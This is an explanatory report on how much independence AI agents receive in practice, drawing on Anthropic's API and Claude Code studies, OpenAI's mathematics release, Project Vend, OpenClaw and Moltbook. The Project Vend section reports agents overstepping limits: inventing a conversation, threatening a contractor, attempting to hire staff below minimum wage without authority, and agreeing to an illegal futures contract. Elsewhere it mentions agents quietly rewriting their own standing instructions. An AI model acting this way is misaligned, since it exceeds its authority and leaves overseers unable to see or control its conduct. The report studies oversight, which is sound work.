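Anthropic had no record of when people stopped agents on its public API, so it had Claude judge whether a person was involved in each tool call, based on the call, the agent's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Claude judged that 73% of tool calls had some human involvement. It also judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

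Having a human in the loop "in some way" is a much weaker condition than having someone step in, and even the 73% figure is probably too high. Claude sometimes mistook other human writing for human involvement, such as text like the comments a website's moderation agent reads, whose writers aren't directing the agent. When Claude judged that no human was involved, Anthropic found in its checks that this was nearly always right. So probably at least 27% of the tool calls had no person taking part in the exchange, although someone may have reviewed the results afterwards.

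The percentages also describe tool calls rather than jobs. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so long jobs weigh heavily in its results. If 500 people each ask an agent for a small, one-step edit, and one person leaves an agent to write a compiler in 500 steps, a human is involved in half of the tool calls but in 500 of the 501 jobs.

People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation because it doesn't know how long the people behind the API calls have been using agents.

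Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for the agent's independence. Actions that scored high on one mostly did not score high on the other. Routine checks on whether a computer system was healthy averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for independence, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged 4.8 and 2.9. Some actions scored high on both, such as planting hidden code to steal access keys (6.0 for risk, 8.0 for independence). Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, but it can't tell from these records which actions were tests or whether the agents' financial trades were carried out.

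### Could agents handle more independence than they get?

Anthropic's idea of a deployment overhang implies that agents could handle more autonomy than people now give them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case. All three companies sell AI systems and would benefit if people used them more freely. Anthropic bases its case on three observations.

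In METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but in ordinary use, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says these figures are not directly comparable, because a time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour job in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns could already be close to the limit of what the model can do. Short turns don't prove that ability is going unused either, since a one-line fix should take only seconds.

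Anthropic's second observation is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If ability alone determined how long agents ran, turn length should have jumped with each new model. But a new model can also be faster, which shortens turns. Anthropic's Fast Mode, for example, generates text 2.5 times as quickly as the regular version of the same model. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would take 18 minutes, and a user who gave the agent twice as much work would still see a shorter turn. Subagents shorten turns too, because they work at the same time. New users who never start long runs also lower the share of long turns. If they double the number of users, that share halves even though nobody has changed their habits.

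Run lengths did jump in later data from Jellyfish Research. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose above 150 minutes while people were first trying Claude Opus 4.7, then settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range. People seem to have tried longer runs and then returned roughly to their old habits. This partly supports Anthropic's view, since it suggests that the normal length of a run depends more on the work and the user than on the model.

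A change that looks more lasting occurred among users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents. Gergely reports in *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor* that the share of developers letting agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month, at about the time Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 came out. Gergely takes this to mean that those developers no longer check the code themselves. They may still review it before releasing it.

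Anthropic's third observation is a direct count of human help. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence than turn length, but it shows only that people helped less as the agent got better, not that the help they still gave was unnecessary. Anthropic's employees are also not typical users of its product.

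To show that agents depend on people's help, an experiment would have to remove some of that help at random and check whether the work got worse. *Wink* (2026) reports a related live experiment that instead added help, in the form of an automatic system that corrects a coding agent when it misbehaves. Sessions with the system had 4.2% fewer interventions by engineers and used 5.3% less text. The reduction in interventions was statistically significant but small.

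Figures from Cursor are evidence against a large overhang. In June 2026, about a third of conversations in which a person sent a cloud agent (one running on remote computers) a single message led to a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns did. Developers accepted a smaller share of the pull requests from the longer conversations, 59% compared with 67%. Multiplying these rates gives an accepted change in roughly 22% of the shortest conversations and at least 47% of the longest. This doesn't prove that the extra messages helped, because people abandon conversations that are going badly and continue the promising ones. Still, people don't seem to be stepping in where the agent would have done as well alone.

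The case for an overhang is strongest for permission requests, because users approve nearly all of them and the pauses rarely change what the agent does. The case is much weaker for corrections, because if users find something wrong with about half of what agents give them, many agents still need the help they are getting.

### Runs with no person present

Almost all of these figures leave out the runs in which people are least involved. Anthropic's Claude Code data cover interactive sessions. Johnston and colleagues excluded turns run by batch scripts, and the Stanford researchers filtered out sessions that appeared to come from bots. Jellyfish didn't identify which sessions were automated. The published rates therefore probably overstate how often people step in across all agent work. The main exception is Anthropic's API estimate, in which at least a quarter of the actions seem to have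 involved no person.

Even an interactive session may have nobody watching it. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, up by nearly 88% since 7 April. That is equivalent to three agents working around the clock, or seven working a ten-hour day. The total includes pauses of up to 30 minutes, so the agents weren't busy the whole time, but one person could not have followed all their work as it happened.

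Few people outside OpenAI run many agents at once yet. OpenAI's staff have no limits on how much they can use Codex, and 28.6% of them ran at least five agents at once at some point during the week Johnston and colleagues examined. About two-thirds of users outside the company never ran more than one at a time. Cursor found a similar divide among its customers. In its most active group, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

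Some companies now plan for agents to work unattended. According to Anthropic, Nuro has agents work overnight on improving its evaluation scores, and people review the finished pull requests in the morning. At Adobe, agents build and verify pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the results. These accounts come from an article promoting auto mode, and Anthropic gives no figures for how many runs fail or how often someone has to step in.

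## Do agents choose their own goals?

OODA Loop's *Agency and Agents*, which reposts the opening of an opinion piece, says that even when AI models became able to do hours of work, people generally had to decide what work to give them. "That is no longer always true," the piece continues. Its main evidence is an incident in July 2026 in which agents organised themselves. But an agent can also choose its own work without breaking any rule, if the deployer has left the choice open.

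### Four things people call a goal

For the invented agent that repairs failing software tests at night, the final purpose is to give the company a product that works. Choosing tasks means deciding which failing test to repair next. The subgoals include reproducing the fault and finding the change that caused it. The test of success is that all tests pass without the agent deleting any.

Goal-setting covers the purpose, the tasks and the test of success, while subgoals fall under instruction. Agents already choose most of their own subgoals, so it is not unusual for an agent to break a job into steps nobody listed. It would be more significant if an agent chose the job or decided its purpose.

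### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so roughly 9% of them led to a published result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

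People gave the model very little instruction. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's earlier solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

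OpenAI's staff had been much more involved earlier in the year. In February, the company attempted First Proof, a set of ten mathematics problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) mentions "manual interactions with the models" during the attempts, and the company later published examples of prompts meant to imitate those interactions. In August, it announced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that people turned the model's arguments into manuscripts with the model's help. The model clearly needed less help by October, but nobody can say exactly how much less because the problems differed each time.

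"A single prompt" means that people instructed the model only once, but they could still have told it a great deal, because a prompt can be one sentence or several pages of suggestions. By Leech and colleagues' count, only ten of the proofs came with the prompt that OpenAI had used. OpenAI says its standard procedure did not produce the most celebrated result, a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the proof needed far more computing than the others.

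The model's own choices were about how to answer. One of the problems OpenAI posed, Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, is whether any algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They could not extend the result to fractions because nobody had found a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers from the fractions. The model found a 62-page proof that doesn't use such a formula.

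The model also had to work out which answer was right. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples, and a person can ask whether a conjecture is true without knowing whether to look for a counterexample. The proof about fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If the model came up with those as steps toward the proof, it in effect set itself new problems. If staff put them in the prompt, people did more of the planning than the phrase "a single prompt" suggests.

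People still chose the problems, but because attempts were cheap, each choice took less thought. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. A mathematician who may spend two years on a problem has to judge beforehand whether it is worth the time and whether she has a chance of solving it. A company that can afford to try every problem on a long list needs much less of that judgement.

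#### Deciding what counts as solved

In mathematics, the problem statement determines most of what counts as success, and a program can do much of the checking. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet done this for the release. They were less worried about the zeta function result, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition in Lean's standard mathematics library.

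OpenAI also decided what to publish and what to withdraw. On 7 October it withdrew three papers because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

#### Whose choice it was

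Many mathematicians objected to the release, partly because of who had set the goal. An advisory group of leading mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped to assemble, had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI took the group's advice on how to publish but kept testing, saying this helps it develop tools for science faster. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had also signed an open letter. According to TechSpot's summary, they warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

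The Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In response, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving pages of new formulas from the self-taught Ramanujan and asking him who had requested them. Aaronson also pointed out that the association does not speak for the whole field, though he agrees that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

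His comparison is a good reply to the idea that research needs an invitation, but it fits OpenAI better than it fits the model. Ramanujan chose his own problems, whereas the model worked on the list it was given. OpenAI decided to have the model attempt these problems now, partly to find out how good it was.

### Project Vend: a shop with a standing goal

OpenAI's staff had to supply a new problem for every run. A deployer can avoid this by giving the agent a standing goal that lasts across runs. *Project Vend* describes an early trial of this by Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment.

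The prompt told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine. Its task was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees. The prompt also limited the size of its orders and told it to hire Andon Labs for physical work at an hourly rate.

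Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The email tool could not send real emails, so when the shop seemed to be dealing with outside suppliers, it was dealing with the people running the experiment.

#### Where the tasks came from

Claudius had wide freedom to choose its work, but many of its best-known decisions began with a customer's request or suggestion. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a run of orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Another suggested taking advance orders for unusual goods, and Claudius then announced a "Custom Concierge" service. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two suppliers.

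Claudius did less well when it had to spot opportunities on its own. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and continued to do so after a customer pointed out the problem.

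The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave away goods and handed out discount codes to anyone who argued for them. After an employee questioned whether a staff discount made sense when nearly every customer was on the staff, Claudius announced a plan to end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Although people had written down the purpose, the agent, Claudius, did not pursue it consistently. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius had one purpose from its prompt, to make money, and another from its training, to please whoever was asking. Anthropic was responsible for both, since it had trained the model and helped run the shop. A company that buys access to a model writes only the prompt, and may find that the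 developer's training has already given the model a conflicting purpose.

For about a day, Claudius also pursued tasks that came from its own false beliefs rather than from its prompt or customers. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and, when a real one corrected it, threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it tried to send a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or exactly how it ended.

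#### A more successful second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published on 18 December 2025, covers the second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and had software for tracking customers, a web browser, and an inventory that showed what it had paid for each item. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. By the end of the phase, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

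Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Claudius had been quoting low prices and optimistic delivery dates as soon as a request came in. The new prompts made it research both before answering, so its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. These procedures were human instructions about method, and they helped an agent that had chosen poor methods when left to itself. Their separate effect can't be measured, because better models and tools arrived at around the same time and employees were growing tired of haggling.

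People also kept some of the most important choices. Claudius named the business "Vendings and Stuff", but Anthropic decided to open it in other cities because employees there felt left out. Anthropic gave Claudius no means of making payments, so that it had to check with a person before buying anything. Staff still delivered the goods and filled the shelves.

#### What a supervising agent added

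Anthropic also tried having a second agent set goals for the first. It introduced a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which could give Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius had to report back to it. One of Cash's messages listed a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and ruled out any price with a margin under 50%. (It also got the amount still to be earned wrong by about $64.)

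Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash, the shop's chief executive, arrived, and the number of items given away fell by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also cost the shop money. Cash turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved almost nine out of ten. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

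Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Some nights the two drifted from business into long conversations about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer prompts. Another new agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more useful. Anthropic thinks this was partly because Clothius had a clearly separate job, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. In this one business, dividing the tasks worked better than adding a manager to choose the targets.

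#### When people had to step in

The agents also took on new tasks that seemed to serve the business but nobody running it would have wanted. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash agreed and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Another employee then told the agents about a 1958 American law that bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until a colleague told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, Claudius mistakenly announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to run the business. The people overseeing the project had to give the post back to Cash.

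A person could rule out any one of these actions in a sentence, but whoever sets a standing goal can't list every bad way of pursuing it. Somebody therefore has to notice when the agent finds one. In the onion case, the person who noticed was a bystander who happened to know an obscure law. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", both for physical tasks and to get them out of awkward situations with customers.

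### Agents that wake on a timer

Claudius had a steady supply of customer requests, but an always-on personal agent may have to look for work itself. The best-known example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent created by the programmer Peter Steinberger, which became popular in early 2026. Users run it on their own computers and talk to it through messaging apps.

OpenClaw's harness includes a timer called the heartbeat. In the early 2026 versions, it started a turn every 30 minutes by default, whether or not the user had sent a message. The prompt for that turn told the model to read a file of standing instructions and deal with anything that needed attention. If nothing did, the model replied with a set phrase and the harness sent the user nothing. Other files described the agent's character, its working rules and what it remembered about the user.

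Suppose a user writes in the file, "Watch my inbox and handle anything urgent." The timer starts each run, which is linkage, and the user has supplied the purpose. The agent chooses the tasks by deciding which emails are urgent. It also largely decides what counts as success, because the user hasn't defined "handle". If the user had written "At nine each morning, send me a list of unread emails from my landlord", the same model on the same timer would have almost nothing to choose. The wording of the file therefore determines how much initiative the agent has, although the timer makes it look as if it acts on its own.

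OpenClaw agents could also edit these files. This may be convenient when a user asks her agent to remember a preference, but over several months the agent could build up standing instructions that she has never read. She could still change them, but she might not know what they were.

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, became the most public test of what agents do when left alone. To join, a user gave their agent instructions that included adding regular Moltbook visits to its heartbeat. Posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness or founded religions soon spread far beyond the forum, and many readers took them as signs that the agents had developed their own goals.

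Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the heartbeat to check this. An agent acting on a timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who keeps prompting it makes the intervals irregular. Li found that none of the viral episodes clearly began with an agent posting on its own, and traced several to accounts with the irregular timing typical of human involvement.

Li's method can detect a person prompting an agent between heartbeats, but timing is indirect evidence, because an agent may also post irregularly if some of its tasks take longer than others. Timing also can't show who wrote the goal. A user could tell an agent once to start a religion and then leave it to the timer for weeks, and its posts would look regular.

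### Who chose the work?

The three cases differ most in who chose the tasks and who decided whether they had succeeded.

| | Mathematics release | Project Vend | Agent on a timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic and Andon Labs, with some influence from training | User |
| Choice of tasks | OpenAI | Claudius, often prompted by customers | Agent, within the standing instructions |
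| Subgoals | Model | Claudius, under procedures set by people | Agent |
| Test of success | The problem's statement, checked by people and software | Profit, as set out in the prompt | Often left to the agent |

One could argue that whoever writes a standing goal has chosen all the work that follows from it. Claudius bought tungsten cubes because Anthropic and Andon Labs had told it to run a shop, and it would have done something else with a different prompt. The two companies could also rewrite the prompt at any time, and did so repeatedly. This is a good argument about the final purpose, which neither Claudius nor OpenAI's model set for itself.

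A person who sets an agent's goal does not necessarily choose its tasks. If the owner of a chain of shops tells her managers to make money and one of them trades in onion contracts, she has not chosen that trade. One test is whether the person who wrote the goal could have listed the tasks in advance. OpenAI could have listed them exactly, because its goal was a list of tasks, but nobody at Anthropic could have listed what Claudius would be doing in its third week.

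But Claudius may not have made these choices entirely on its own either. If an employee asks for a metal cube and the agent orders one, the employee supplied the idea and the agent only agreed to it. The opportunities it missed suggest it was better at responding to requests than at deciding for itself what the shop needed. In METR's tests of judgement, models were also weaker on work whose quality a program can't check, and choosing what a business should do next is that kind of work.

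An experiment could separate these influences by giving several models the same shop, prompt and customers, and then giving one model several different prompts. The agent would be making the important choices if the work changed mainly with the model, and the prompt's author would be if it changed mainly with the prompt. Project Vend can't settle the question, because its models, prompts, tools and customers' habits all changed over the same months. Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which different models manage a vending business. A simulation would make the comparison easier, but it would not include the Anthropic employees whose requests gave Claudius so much of its work.

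For a deployer, the practical difference is how much harm a bad choice can do. When OpenAI picked a problem that its model couldn't solve, it wasted perhaps a few hundred dollars of computing. When Claudius and its chief executive picked a bad task, they nearly committed the shop to an illegal contract. A deployer who lets an agent choose its tasks doesn't have to write a prompt for each one, but does need a way to find out what the agent has chosen before it acts.

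## Who decides how the work is done?

Most decisions about a task come after someone has chosen it. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets customers download their invoices can decide which approach to take, which files to change and which commands to run, or leave those choices to the agent. In Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions.

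The roughly 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so the study shows broadly how people use the agent but can't show how any one person's habits changed.

### Counting the decisions in a session

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each session and list every meaningful decision. The model labelled a decision as planning if it was about what to do, which approach to take or what counted as done, and as execution if it was about details such as what code to write or which commands to run. It then credited each decision to the user or Claude.

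Suppose the model finds 30 decisions in the invoice session, 10 of them planning and 20 execution, and the user makes the average share of each:

| Type of decision | Number | Made by the user | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning: what to build and what counts as done | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Planning: which approach to take | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Execution | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All decisions | 30 | 11 | 37% |

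Anthropic reports planning as a single category that includes both setting goals and choosing an approach, so the split between them here is invented. In this session the user makes 70% of the planning decisions but only 7 of the 26 decisions about method (27%). If people do nearly all of the goal-setting, as seems likely, their share of decisions about the approach must be below 70%.

The overall figure of 37% means very little. If the model had counted every edit and command separately, it might have found 60 execution decisions instead of 20. A user who made a fifth of them would have made 12, bringing her total to 19 of 70 decisions, or 27%. Her share would have dropped by ten percentage points without any change in who controlled the work. Anthropic avoids this problem by reporting planning and execution separately, but the same problem can arise within each category. The count also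 gives a choice of database the same weight as a choice of file name.

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses a questionnaire in which developers rate who should handle whole responsibilities, such as designing an agent's safety boundaries or splitting work into pieces that a person can review, on a five-step scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Because this method involves no counting, the results can't depend on how finely a model divides up the work. However, they show developers' opinions about how people should share work with agents, rather than how people actually share it.

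#### How far to trust the model's count

Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic records. For example, more than 90% of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. Anthropic's researchers did not read individual transcripts, and warn that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

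Some decisions are also hard to attribute to either the user or the agent. Claude Code often stops to offer a choice between approaches. If the agent proposes three ways to produce the invoices and the user picks the second, she made the final choice, but the agent chose the options. If she replies "whatever you think", the agent arguably made the whole decision.

All the sessions come from one company's product. An agent trained to continue when a task is ambiguous, instead of asking as Claude does, would probably leave its users with fewer planning decisions. The study also leaves out unattended runs, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so people's share of decisions across all Claude Code work is probably lower than the study's 70% and 20%.

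### Expertise and longer stretches of work

A typical session had about four turns. Each user message led to around ten actions on average, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. About 2% of sessions averaged more than 100 actions per message, and roughly one in 2,300 averaged more than 500.

Claude did more between messages when it made more of the decisions. It took about eight actions per turn in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

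It also did more for people who knew the subject well. Anthropic had the model rate each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. The rating depends little on job title. A senior engineer asking her first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if he specifies exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices that it mishandles an unusual month-end case.

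Each message from a novice set off about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Part of that gap comes from differences in the work they bring. Anthropic found that actions per message rose by 9% with each step up the expertise scale, after allowing for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41%, while the raw figures show a 140% increase.

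An agent can therefore work independently for a long time for two different reasons. It may take many steps on the accountant's script without asking him anything because he has given it rules to test the script against. Another user may get an equally long run because he has no view on the approach and lets the agent choose. The number of actions per message would be the same in both cases, although the accountant has much more control over the result.

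#### Do experts get better results?

Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved their goal and the transcript contained hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. Novices had at least partial success, which needs no hard evidence, in 77% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher had it in 91% to 92%, so most sessions without verified success were not failures.

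Expertise also mattered when a session ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code having been written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts reached verified success in 15% of their troubled sessions, compared with 4% for novices. The experts' troubled sessions involved work worth about twice as much on average, so it is less likely that they recovered more often just because their problems were easier.

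These comparisons adjust for the type, value and subject of the work, the month, and whether the user had a software-related occupation. They can't rule out that success affects the expertise rating. The model based that rating partly on whether Claude had to correct the user, and it counted a user's complaints as evidence of failure. Someone whose session is going badly for other reasons might write vaguer messages and get corrected more often, and so be rated a novice. An experiment could avoid this by giving the same people the same task with either a vague or a precise brief.

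A working grasp of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit, since results improved much more from novice to intermediate than from intermediate to expert. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic suggests managers may just be more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

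Employers may reward something broader than knowledge of a subject. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise and implementation. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Claude Code results, because the expertise rating partly measures judgement, such as whether a user asks the agent to verify the right things.

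### Has people's share of planning changed?

Anthropic gives the 70% planning share as one average for the whole seven months, so it can't show whether people were handing more planning to the agent by April than in October.

Even a monthly figure would be hard to interpret, because the work changed so much. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together went from about 10% to 20%. If people had always made 60% of the planning decisions when fixing code and 75% in other sessions, their average share would have risen from 70% to 72% over that period without anyone changing how they worked.

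The closest thing to a trend comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations on Claude.ai, its chat site, by how the person works with the model. In a "directive" conversation, the person hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. Anthropic counts these as automated, along with "feedback loops" such as asking for an edited email and then asking for it to be more casual. It counts a conversation as augmented if the person uses Claude to learn something, check their own work or develop a piece of work together. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) gave these shares:

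| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automated, including directive | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Augmented | 56% | 47% | 52% |

The share of fully delegated requests rose by 12 percentage points from January to August, then fell by seven points by November. Anthropic still thought the trend was towards automation and that the August figure had exaggerated its speed. But there are only three measurements, and the case for a trend rests mainly on the November figure being higher than the January one.

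The November fall occurred across many kinds of work, so a change in what people used Claude for is unlikely to explain all of it. Anthropic suggests that new features such as file creation and persistent memory may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. In its next report, based on a week in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmented use had risen slightly again on Claude.ai, and that automated use had fallen sharply among customers who connect their own software to Claude.

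Meanwhile, coding work was moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude.ai conversations about computing and mathematics fell by 18%. If people now use an agent when they want to delegate a whole coding job, the Claude.ai figures leave out some of the most heavily delegated work. The share of directive requests on Claude.ai could then fall even as people delegated more overall.

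People who had used Claude for at least six months were also less likely than newer users to give it directive requests and more likely to develop work with it over several messages. Their conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often, and the gap was still three to four points after Anthropic adjusted for the task and other differences. They may have learned to get more out of Claude by staying involved, or people who got poor results may have stopped using it before six months.

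#### Delegating a request or delegating the decisions

Some directive requests leave the agent little to decide. If a person asks for a document to be translated, the original text largely determines the result, but a request to build a website leaves hundreds of choices open, even if the person comes back several times to change the colours.

In a later Economic Index report, using data from spring 2026, Anthropic measured this more directly by having a model rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 for "none" to 5 for "extreme". Calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored high. Sessions in Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than those in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the gap came from people asking for different kinds of output, and the rest came from people leaving more to Claude on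 the same kinds of task.

Half of the chat and Cowork conversations that produced a blog post took 13 or more rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human message. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's more capable Opus models far more often, but that explains only some of the difference. When Anthropic compared only sessions using Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained. Anthropic concludes that the choice of product probably matters more than the choice of model. The people who choose Claude Code may also differ from those who use chat, and some may already have been more willing to delegate.

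### Putting the instructions in writing beforehand

A user who sends one message instead of 13 may still give as much guidance, by putting it in a longer message or in a document for the agent to read first.

*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how people supervise coding agents, found that developers often concentrated their effort in planning. One wrote a "change contract" before prompting the agent, setting out "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". A contract for the invented agent that repairs tests at night might let it edit only the failing test and the code under test, require every other feature to behave as before, and put the payment system off limits. The engineer would then have to think of forbidden changes the day before instead of catching them while the agent was working.

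Agents help write these plans. Some developers brought a draft to the agent and had it look for weak points, and others used a saved procedure that had the agent interview them about missing details. A question such as "Should old invoices use the new layout?" can prompt a developer to decide something she had not thought about. She still makes that decision, but the agent influences which decisions it brings to her and which it makes itself.

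Several developers also divided the plan into smaller tasks and kept the plan visible throughout, instead of relying on the agent to remember it.

Writing good instructions sometimes takes more time than the agent saves. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 38% of developers said they work without an agent when guiding and correcting it would be more effort than doing the task, and 51% said they do so when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. When developers delegate, 41% use different models for different stages, such as one for planning and another for writing the code, and the choice of planning model can affect many later decisions.

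### Instructions that stay in force

A specification covers one job, so developers put guidance that applies to every job in standing files, which the agent reads whenever it starts work on a project. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and Codex reads AGENTS.md. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) records that Anthropic has since added support for AGENTS.md to Claude Code, so the same file can now instruct agents from rival companies.

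*Agent READMEs* (2025) searched 8,370 open-source projects where coding agents had already contributed and found 2,303 agent instruction files in 1,925 of them. So fewer than a quarter of these projects had any in late 2025. Developers may also keep personal instruction files on their own computers, which a search of public projects would miss.

Much of the information in these files is practical. *On the Use of Agentic Coding Manifests* (2025) found that the most common content in CLAUDE.md files was how to build and run the software, followed by details of the implementation and the overall design. About half of the files gave an overview of the system. A longer file doesn't always mean that people control more of the work, because some instructions restrict the agent much more than others. A line with the command that runs the tests mostly just saves the agent from having to find it, while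 a line forbidding any new outside software rules out many possible solutions.

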